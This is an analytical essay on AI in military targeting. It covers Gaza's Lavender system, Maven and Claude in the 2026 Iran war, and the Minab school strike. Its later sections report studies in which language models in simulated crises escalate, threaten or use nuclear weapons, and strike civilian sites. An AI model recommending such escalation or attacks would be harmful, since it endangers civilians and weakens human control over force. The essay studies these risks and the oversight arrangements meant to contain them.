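Israel's military reportedly used one program to suggest buildings as targets and another to suggest people. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identifies buildings and facilities that militants may be using. According to The Conversation, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2023 that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Lavender marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly monitors people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. If these descriptions are right, one error by Lavender could lead to an attack on a whole household.

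Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Abraham (2024) for *'Lavender'*, an investigation in +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The sources alleged that the army relied almost completely on the program in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers did not have to check why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). One source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to make sure that the person was male.

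The Israeli military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the software's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. This does not contradict the allegation, because a person can make a decision in 20 seconds. To refute it, the military would have to publish how long its officers took and what they looked at. However, the 20-second figure comes from one person describing their own practice, and other officers may have taken longer.

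+972 also reported that about 10% of Lavender's choices were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though nobody has shown that it did or that the army attacked everyone listed. Checking the target's sex would catch few of these errors, because a man who merely shared a militant's name would pass the check.

Later reporting placed the cause more in the confidence levels that commanders accepted than in the software itself. In an invented example, a program scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Of the 2,000 people who score above 90, 95% are militants, as are 60% of the 10,000 who score between 70 and 90. A commander who requires a score above 90 gets a list with 100 wrong names. Lowering the cut-off to 70 expands the list to 12,000 names, 4,100 of them wrong, with the same software. An officer checking one name at a time might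 never notice that the cut-off had changed.

If something like this happened in Gaza, the most important decision was how much doubt to tolerate, and commanders made it before any reviewing officer saw a name. Israel has not published the thresholds it used, so this also remains an allegation.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The average was about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

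Maven, which combines intelligence feeds and ranks the forces that could strike a target, supported these operations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven also generated courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, credited AI with reducing processes from hours or days to seconds. Some of the benefit was unrelated to choosing targets. Brennan quotes the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying threat intelligence reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which made American crews safer.

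The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. Brennan calls it an additional reasoning layer within Maven. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts do not establish whether Claude proposed places that no analyst had considered or sorted targets that analysts had already listed. The Pentagon also used another language model, Grok, in Maven, according to a US government legal brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

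In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the school strike, according to The Next Web. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

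A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Each review can take longer than that, because a headquarters can review many targets at once and some before the war starts. The numbers of reviewers and days below are assumptions, because the Pentagon has not published the real ones.

| Assumed arrangement for 1,000 targets | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, working for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
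| Twenty reviewers in parallel, working for 24 hours | Almost 29 minutes |
| The same twenty, with two people checking each target separately | About 14 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers in parallel, eight hours a day for 30 days before the war | 4.8 hours |

US forces prepared at least some of the targets in advance. In a letter that Senator Kaine's office (2026) published in July, Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon about the "preselected lists of targets" used in the initial strikes, which included the school. Reviewers may have had hours for each target, or they may have approved old lists without checking them again, and the rate of strikes is compatible with both. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence,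 which is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

The Pentagon's records could show how careful the review was. Logs of when each reviewer opened and closed a target's file would show how long they spent on it, and the dates of the images they opened would show whether they had looked at recent ones. A count of the targets that reviewers rejected or sent back would help show whether the review changed anything. Investigators would also need a record of every warning the software displayed, who dismissed it, and why. To establish Claude's role, they would need to know what users asked it about each target, what it answered, and whether the target was already on a list.

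### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in its October update. O'Connor reports 156 dead, 120 of them children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that at least 123 children died. Early reports of at least 175 dead were probably too high.

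Evidence independent of anonymous officials indicates that the missiles were American. Just Security identifies them as Tomahawks and notes that no other country in the war is known to have any. Munitions experts examined pictures of the fragments, and Bellingcat investigators located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door on the same day.

That base belongs to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the school building was once part of it. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone, and that the building had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Anyone who studied a recent image would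 have had good reason to doubt that the building was still military.

A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but the tool that held the note had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had got there.

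### What US officials blamed

At first, officials played down the role of AI. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported that they considered AI an "unlikely" cause and suspected human error. In March, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people.

More serious claims followed in July, when three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed these warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who described a series of preventable failures. Torpey's summary of these failures includes relying too much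 on Palantir's AI technology. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The July and September accounts could both be true, even though one describes people ignoring software and the other describes them trusting it too much. A staff might assume that any target shown in Maven had already been checked, a form of automation bias, and also dismiss alerts about old data because there were so many. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carried such an alert and re-verifying each took half an hour. Clearing them all would take 300 hours of work, and a staff preparing for a war might well skip it.

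Palantir's reply could also be true, because software can work as designed while displaying a wrong record. But the design may be partly at fault. If the program had blocked a target from being sent for approval until someone had looked at a recent image, the warning would have been much harder to bypass.

All of these accounts come from people with their own interests to protect. Officers who approved the target have a reason to blame the software, and the company that sells it has a reason to blame the officers. The September account probably deserves more weight than the March guesses because its sources took part in the review, but nobody outside the government can check it against the document.

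In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that the Pentagon is responsible and compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Her argument is convincing about where the error began, since the label on the school was out of date years before Maven ran a language model. It is less convincing as a reason to discount AI's role. If software lets a force strike 1,000 targets in a day instead of 50, the force needs to check twenty times as many old records, and it may not have enough people to do it.

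Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, takes a position between the two. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

### Which stage failed?

The OODA loop is useful here as a checklist. The entries in the Gaza column below are correct only if the allegations are true, and those in the Minab column are based on the press reports.

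| Stage | Gaza, if the allegations are true | Minab, according to reports |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence | Satellite images showed the changes, and an analyst noticed them |
| Orient | Lavender marked some people wrongly, and commanders accepted too much doubt | The target database still listed a military building |
| Decide | Some officers approved a name in about 20 seconds | Officials bypassed warnings to re-verify |
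| Act and check the result | Not known | Some personnel knew within hours that US forces had hit the school |

In Minab, the first failure was at the orientation stage. The United States had the correct information for almost seven years but never corrected the record that commanders used. The decision stage was then the last chance to catch the mistake. Ranking aircraft or munitions faster could not have helped, because the building would have stayed on the target list.

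Different software might have helped. A program that searched every database for notes about a target could have found the analyst's warning, and one that compared each target with recent images could have flagged the play area. Lewis says that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. The case is therefore evidence against how the Pentagon used AI in targeting, but not against every use of it.

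What went wrong in Gaza depends on which allegation is right. If officers had only 20 seconds to review each target, the decision stage was too weak to catch errors from earlier stages. If commanders accepted low confidence levels, even careful officers might have approved many wrong names, because a militant's cousin could have looked much like a militant in the intelligence they saw. Longer reviews would fix the first problem but might do little about the second.

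### What the Pentagon has released

The US government has said very little officially. President Donald Trump at first tried to blame Iran, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged at a briefing in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. According to Airwars, the United States had still not officially admitted causing civilian harm by June, and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Yet an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school, according to the AP's reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

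A general from outside Central Command conducted the investigation. Members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had not yet released them.

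Congress also held a hearing on AI targeting on 16 September. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI takes on more of the work of identifying targets and leaves less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, notes that the concern extends beyond weapons that select and engage targets themselves. The Minab strike supports the warning about human approval, which did not prevent it, but is weaker evidence that AI leaves less time to intervene. The school was on a list prepared before the war, so officials may have had plenty of time to check it again and chosen not to.

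### Do such strikes cost the attacker legitimacy?

Summers argues that they do, and that the harm is strategic as well as moral. On this view, much of NATO's strength comes from a shared belief that its members use force within the law and under democratic scrutiny. Partners who stop believing this may stop cooperating. AI could make the problem worse because it speeds up finding targets but not judging whether striking them is wise.

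To explain this judgement, Summers uses British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law ("could we") and a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea ("should we"). For example, intelligence might show that a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths is in a compound in a crowded district. A strike might be lawful but could still anger a government whose support a peace settlement will need, divide the coalition, or end the cooperation of residents who have been passing on information. No fixed rule settles whether to strike in such a case, and a program that ranks options by speed and expected civilian harm, like the one in the launcher example, would leave these political effects out.

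The German technology site heise online (2026) reported that the UN considers the Minab strike a war crime, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crime investigation. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes. On 24 November, Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council that the United States and Israel had used AI as an instrument of aggression.

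However, condemnation does not show that allies cooperated less. Iran would have denounced the war whatever software its enemies used, and many of the critics already opposed it. Better evidence would be an ally that refused the use of a base, withheld intelligence or changed its vote, and gave the strike as its reason. It is also hard to separate the reaction to AI from the reaction to the deaths. Semafor suggests that people will judge civilian deaths caused by automation differently from those caused by humans, even if autonomous weapons turn out to be safer overall. Researchers could test this by giving people accounts of a strike that differ only in whether AI helped choose the target.

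A commander could also object that if a policy adviser spends an hour considering the compound, the target may escape and kill more soldiers. Summers accepts that armed forces cannot maintain their current form of oversight at machine speed and wants them to redesign it, using the same technology to improve the review. That seems feasible for the "could we" question, where software can check dates, maps and lists of protected sites. It is harder for the "should we" question, because the answer often depends on how a particular ally or community will react. Neither improvement would address the damage caused by official silence, which the Pentagon could reduce by publishing its investigation.

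## Does faster decision-making bring advantage or escalation?

US commanders said AI mainly saved them time in the Iran war, and many strategists expect the side that saves more time to win. Speed clearly helps with a few tasks, such as shooting down missiles, but there is little evidence that it wins campaigns. Critics fear that fast, automated decisions will make crises escalate. Their reasoning is good, and something similar has happened in financial markets. However, most experiments so far have tested language models acting alone in invented crises, which is weak evidence of how a headquarters run by people would act.

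### Where seconds count

Suppose a warship's radar detects missiles 30 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre per second. If an officer needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot, the ship can respond to only three missiles before the rest arrive. Software that needed half a second per missile could respond to 60, if the ship had enough interceptors. Training might make the officer a little faster, but it would not close a twentyfold gap.

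Targets on land also move. The artillery battery in the earlier example kept shelling places that a launcher had just left, because the battery's cycle took six minutes and the launcher crew's took four.

Military planners in the United States and China can each point to the other country as a reason to speed up decisions. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes a Pentagon report that calls for the American decision cycle to run faster than an adversary's. It also cites an article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that predicts machines will increasingly replace human observation, judgement and action. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has said that AI can make commanders' decisions more accurate as well as faster (quoted in Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*).

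Michael Raska, who studies military innovation in Singapore, takes the argument furthest with the idea of a "super-OODA loop", in which AI runs most of the cycle at machine speed and people mainly set the limits of the mission. His RSIS commentary *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) notes that AI can search drone footage in seconds when people might take hours. It predicts that within two decades such systems will intercept hypersonic missiles under preset rules, and that squadrons of uncrewed aircraft will manoeuvre faster than an enemy can detect them. In a later policy note, *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), Raska writes that "super" is not meant as praise and that the concept is still largely theoretical.

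The case for speed is strongest when there are few possible actions, the target is hard to mistake for anything else, and waiting means getting hit. It is weaker when the decision is not the slowest step. If a staff needs four minutes to approve a strike and the aircraft needs ten to arrive, cutting approval to four seconds reduces the total from 14 minutes to about ten. That helps against a target that will leave in 12 minutes, but not against one that will stay for an hour.

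In a similar case from Raska's own historical account, the American Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12% of the time in the Vietnam War, so deciding sooner to fire one would have gained a pilot little. The US Navy improved its results dramatically by giving pilots realistic combat training in the Top Gun programme.

### If both sides speed up

Speed is an advantage only if the opponent is slower. Suppose two headquarters each take 60 minutes to make a decision. If one buys software that cuts this to six minutes, it can make ten decisions in the time the other makes one. If the other buys the same software, neither is faster, and each has 54 fewer minutes to check its information before deciding.

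Daniels argues that the OODA loop offers a simple way to compare powers that may use AI similarly, but draws attention to speed and away from the quality of decisions and how well people and machines work together. Acting quickly can also make bad information more harmful, because a staff may act on a false report before the correction arrives.

A supporter of speed could reply that both sides might prefer to be slow, but neither can risk being the only slow one. This argument is convincing for missile defence, but less so for decisions such as whether to mobilise an army, because a country can also gain time by hiding, dispersing or protecting its forces. If its launchers can survive a first strike, it doesn't have to fire them first.

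Some of Daniels's other objections are now dated. Daniels wrote in 2021 that software recognised images poorly outside certain conditions, and that the best near-term uses of AI were in maintenance and other support work. Armed forces have since used AI to help find thousands of targets, although painted trucks may still confuse it. The point about relative speed does not depend on AI performing poorly and, if anything, becomes more important as the software on both sides improves.

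### Can a machine orient?

James Johnson, a politics scholar at the University of Aberdeen when his article appeared, argues that machines cannot supply orientation, the centre of Boyd's loop. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but war rarely repeats itself, and an enemy will change its behaviour to break the pattern. Johnson argues that people can cope with new situations because, unlike machines, they infer the best explanation from incomplete evidence, reflect on their own thinking (metacognition) and draw on experience. He adds that armed forces cannot contain the problem by restricting AI to small tactical decisions, because those decisions can have strategic effects.

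The claim about metacognition looks outdated, at least as a description of what models can produce. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models assessed their own forecasting ability, described their opponents' beliefs and planned deceptions. The prompts asked for much of this self-assessment, so it doesn't show that a model would question itself unasked. The self-assessment also did little to change the models' actions. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

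Johnson's objection therefore still holds, but more narrowly. A model can now describe a possible mistake in its reasoning and still make it, as people also do. In the planning test described earlier, models were also weak at making judgements that weren't stated in any document.

Other parts of the argument do not depend on how good the models are. Johnson notes that there are almost no data on nuclear war, so an AI would have to learn from simulations. A better model can't fix this, but no living commander has fought a nuclear war either. The lack of data is a reason to distrust confident predictions from both. Johnson also asks which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should seek peace. These questions are about what a country values, and a more accurate machine would still lack the authority to answer them. The Minab strike supports the claim about containment, since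 one wrong entry in a target list led to condemnation at the United Nations.

### Cheaper prediction and the demand for judgement

Avi Goldfarb, of the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, of Georgia Tech, reach a similar conclusion from economics. They divide a decision into four parts, which a Georgia Tech summary lists as data, prediction, judgement and action. Judgement here means working out the best way to act, given one's goals and values. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement used alongside it, though war often lacks both.

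Suppose a staff used to receive 20 predictions a day about enemy movements and software now provides 1,000. If one in ten calls for a response, the commander and staff must make 100 decisions a day instead of two, even though the software saves the analysts time.

The argument is weaker if software can also do part of the judging. In the earlier example of three ways to strike a launcher, a program could weigh delay against danger to civilians once the commander had set a penalty for each civilian at risk. A better program could apply that penalty to all 100 decisions. Newer models may therefore let the commander judge less often, perhaps only once, but that judgement would matter more than before because one number would affect every case.

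Armed forces may not exercise more judgement even when they need more of it. US officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence at a time when careful checks were especially important.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect organisations that adopt AI to become more complex, and opponents to attack those organisations' data and judgement, according to the abstract quoted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). In an earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they called human judgement a strategic liability as well as an organisational strength. If they are right, AI may produce slower and more confused wars than either its supporters or its critics expect.

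### The digital fog of war

Raska describes the promise of AI-driven loops, but the policy note is mostly about their risks. It calls one of these risks the "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of differing reliability interpret each event and people cannot tell quickly enough which interpretation to trust. Commanders used to be uncertain because they had too little information.

One expert told Raska that armed forces decide where to point their sensors based on what they have already analysed. This can perpetuate a mistake. If software wrongly classifies the northern front as quiet and sends the drones south, they won't collect the evidence that would reveal the error. Raska also warns that systems tuned for speed may work well in controlled settings but fail in the face of surprise or deception, and that they leave people less time to consider proportionality or hold back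 from escalation.

Raska makes four recommendations:

- Military schools should teach officers to question what AI produces and to manage escalation when time is short.
- Someone should be clearly responsible for every output, and commanders should be able to question and override it.
- Forces should protect their systems by validating data and testing them against deliberate manipulation.
- International rules should cover command software as well as autonomous weapons.

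These are reasonable, but the second would not work at the speeds Raska describes. If a system acts within one second and an officer needs ten seconds to understand the display, the officer cannot override it in time. Data checks and testing don't have this problem because people can do them before a crisis. Better models may fail less often in unexpected situations, but people will still have to settle who is responsible. If the models are also faster, officers will have even less time to override them.

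### How two automated systems can escalate together

Two systems can escalate a crisis even if neither malfunctions for long, because each one's reaction becomes the other's evidence of a threat. In this invented example, sides A and B each normally keep ten drones near a border. Each uses software that launches 1.2 extra drones for every extra drone it detects on the other side. One morning, A's radar mistakes five birds for drones.

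| Reaction | Extra drones in the air on that side | Time if each reaction takes 30 seconds | Time if each reaction takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (side A) | 6 | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 2 (side B) | 7 | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| 3 (side A) | 9 | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 6 (side B) | 15 | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10 (side B) | 31 | 5 minutes | 5 hours |

The birds may have flown away by the second reaction, but that no longer matters because A now sees real drones. Each side can truthfully say it is only responding to the other.

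The escalation in this example happens because each side responds with more than it sees, not because of speed. If each put up only 0.8 extra drones for every one it saw, the same false alarm would fade to less than one drone by the eighth reaction, however fast the software was. But speed determines whether anyone has time to step in. At the slower pace, officers have hours to telephone the other side, while at the faster pace the crisis may be well under way before they have read the first report.

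Johnson makes a related point, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there is little slack between parts, so one quickly affects the next. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by RAND, a US research organisation, in which decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation and weaker deterrence. The machines also responded less well than people might have to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

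Something similar happened in US financial markets on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two US regulators from later that year, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. Fast automated traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prices fell steeply, then began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Researchers have disputed how much the selling program contributed, but the crash shows that automated systems can amplify one another's reactions.

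The comparison with war is limited because no neutral party can stop two air forces at once, as the exchange could stop buyers and sellers. Exchanges also later cancelled many of the most extreme trades, but a strike that has killed people cannot be undone. Rival states could agree in advance on delays and telephone links, but each would have to trust the other to honour the agreement during a crisis.

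### Language models in simulated crises

The best-known early experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models. In each run, one model controlled eight invented nations that interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, it chose each nation's actions from 27 options, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored these actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

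All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, so its results mostly show what such training had prevented in the other models.

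Instructions can change these results substantially. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, and a model that surrendered at once would also have scored low. A different instruction could presumably make a model more aggressive.

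Drinkall adapted the same design to test whom the models would attack. Six invented nations faced a crisis over 14 turns, choosing three of 30 actions each turn. Three models each played 30 games, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian sites, such as hospitals, and on "dual-use" sites that also serve armed forces, such as railway stations. Drinkall also used casualty figures from past attacks to estimate the average and worst civilian harm.

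| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites struck per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Games with at least one such strike | About 67% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Dual-use sites struck per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian sites in significantly more games than either of the other models. The number of civilian sites struck differed significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the models did not differ clearly on dual-use sites. The region mattered less than the choice of model. Average expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have missed the worst behaviour.

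Five of the 30 actions were strikes on civilian sites. If the six nations had chosen all 252 of their actions at random, they would have hit about 42 such sites per game. The models therefore avoided these strikes most of the time, though a human staff officer would probably be dismissed for proposing to bomb a hospital even once. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression.

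Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models and reached results that at first seem incompatible. In Payne's 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose from 30 options every turn without seeing the opponent's choice. They could announce one action and take another, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than intended. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever made a concession; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

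In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put single questions to eight models. The questions covered 76 escalation scenarios and 75 scenarios on other nuclear policies, in many versions and five times each, which produced about 380,000 answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers on escalation were nuclear threats or nuclear use. Nuclear use alone never exceeded 1.9% for any model.

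Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of such games, and a player with a 5% chance would do so in about 56%. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the available options, the opponents' provocations and the setup of each game. A small risk per decision can add up to a large one over a long crisis, and faster decision-making allows more decisions each day.

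Payne's most relevant finding for tempo is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with deadlines. However, the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and the deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking about each one. The result suggests that a model may gamble when it faces certain defeat by a fixed date, but it does not show that quicker thinking makes a model more aggressive.

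### From a simulation to a headquarters

Simulations can show that a model can make dangerous recommendations and that small changes affect its answers. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, some of a model's answers were nuclear options and others were non-nuclear. Nuclear options also made up 31% of answers advising North Korea, compared with about 10% of those advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real policies. A staff that asks such a model only once could mistake one of several possible answers for settled advice, so it should at least ask several times and check how much the answers vary.

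The simulations cannot show how often a real headquarters would escalate. In most of them, nobody questioned the model's choice, consulted an ally or asked for more information. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options. The models did so in 19% of escalation answers, often proposing combinations or conditions instead. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says it does not aim to show that models behave like human decision-makers or states.

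Comparisons with people are also scarce. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues collected people's answers to the same scenarios. None of these experiments varied how long anyone had to think, which is the main issue in the dispute over speed. Researchers could give similar staffs the same crisis, with either ten minutes or an hour for each decision, and let half of each group use a language model. If the model mainly helped the hurried staffs avoid mistakes, that would support the case for AI under time pressure. Critics would have much better evidence than they have now if those staffs escalated more with the model than without it.

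## How much human involvement should be kept, and of what kind?

Even if experiments showed that language models made hurried staffs calmer and more accurate, armed forces would still have to decide how much to leave to the models. The reasons for keeping people involved include better decisions, but also responsibility for what happens, respect for the people under attack, and political control over the use of force. Each reason supports a different kind of involvement, so no single rule, such as requiring a person to approve every strike, can satisfy them all. The most defensible arrangement depends on the decision. People should probably set limits in advance for missile defence, examine each target before an attack on a building, and decide for themselves whether to start a campaign.

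### Four reasons for keeping people involved

People notice things nobody told them to look for. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) gives the examples of insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles. A person could recognise either scene, while a program might register only armed fighters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds the example of an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law may allow an attack on that soldier, but many people would hesitate.

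This reason holds only while people do better than machines. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) repeats the ICRC's distinction between objections that depend on the limits of technology and ethical objections that don't. If software became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, objections about accuracy would become arguments for using it.

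A machine cannot bear responsibility, however accurate it becomes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is unethical if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that we can still blame a commander who activates such a weapon, because the commander chose to do so and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

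That seems right about the risk, but less so about each individual death. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000 can answer for accepting that rate. If the manufacturer had hidden a fault that raised the rate to one in 20, it would take on much of the blame. Responsibility therefore requires someone with honest information about the risks and the authority to refuse, but that person doesn't have to approve every shot.

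Under the argument from dignity, humans should be more involved. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, said that a machine "cannot fathom the significance of the killing or maiming of a human being", according to Lawfare. In Heyns's view, an autonomous weapon reduces a person to an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity. On this view, using the weapon would be wrong even if it obeyed the law as well as soldiers do.

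The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher disagrees that death by an autonomous weapon is demeaning in itself. He accepts that such weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but so could remotely controlled missiles and drones. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* asks whether weapons that kill precisely and immediately might even be an improvement. Artillery crews also kill people whom they never see and who cannot plead with them. Sharkey sees many strong reasons to ban autonomous weapons but concludes that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone. The dignity argument is most convincing when software selects individual people, because it would require someone to consider each of them before an attack. It hardly applies to shooting down a missile, which has nobody on board.

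Political control concerns whether and why a country fights. Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose work Sharkey reviews, argues that autonomous weapons could remove a major disincentive to war because leaders could attack without risking their own soldiers' lives. Cruise missiles already weaken this disincentive, so autonomy would extend an existing problem, and having a sergeant approve every shot would not solve it.

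| Reason | Who needs to be involved | When | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | Anyone who can improve the result | Whenever there is time to do so | An approver who is less accurate than the software |
| Responsibility | Someone who knows the risks and can refuse | Before activating the system | An operator who takes the blame for hidden faults |
| Dignity | Someone who considers the people to be killed | Before each attack on people | A signature on a list of names |
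| Political control | Elected leaders and senior commanders | Before a campaign and as it changes | Approval of each shot by a junior officer |

### Approval of every use of force

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that the law should require an informed and considered human judgement before a life is taken. Unlike the rules of chess, he says, the rules of war have to be interpreted. For example, the ICRC's guidelines allow an attack on a civilian only if the civilian's actions harm military operations seriously enough, cause that harm directly, and are meant to support one side. A camera would show much the same movements whether a man loading crates onto a rebel lorry was supplying ammunition, delivering flour or obeying someone with a gun.

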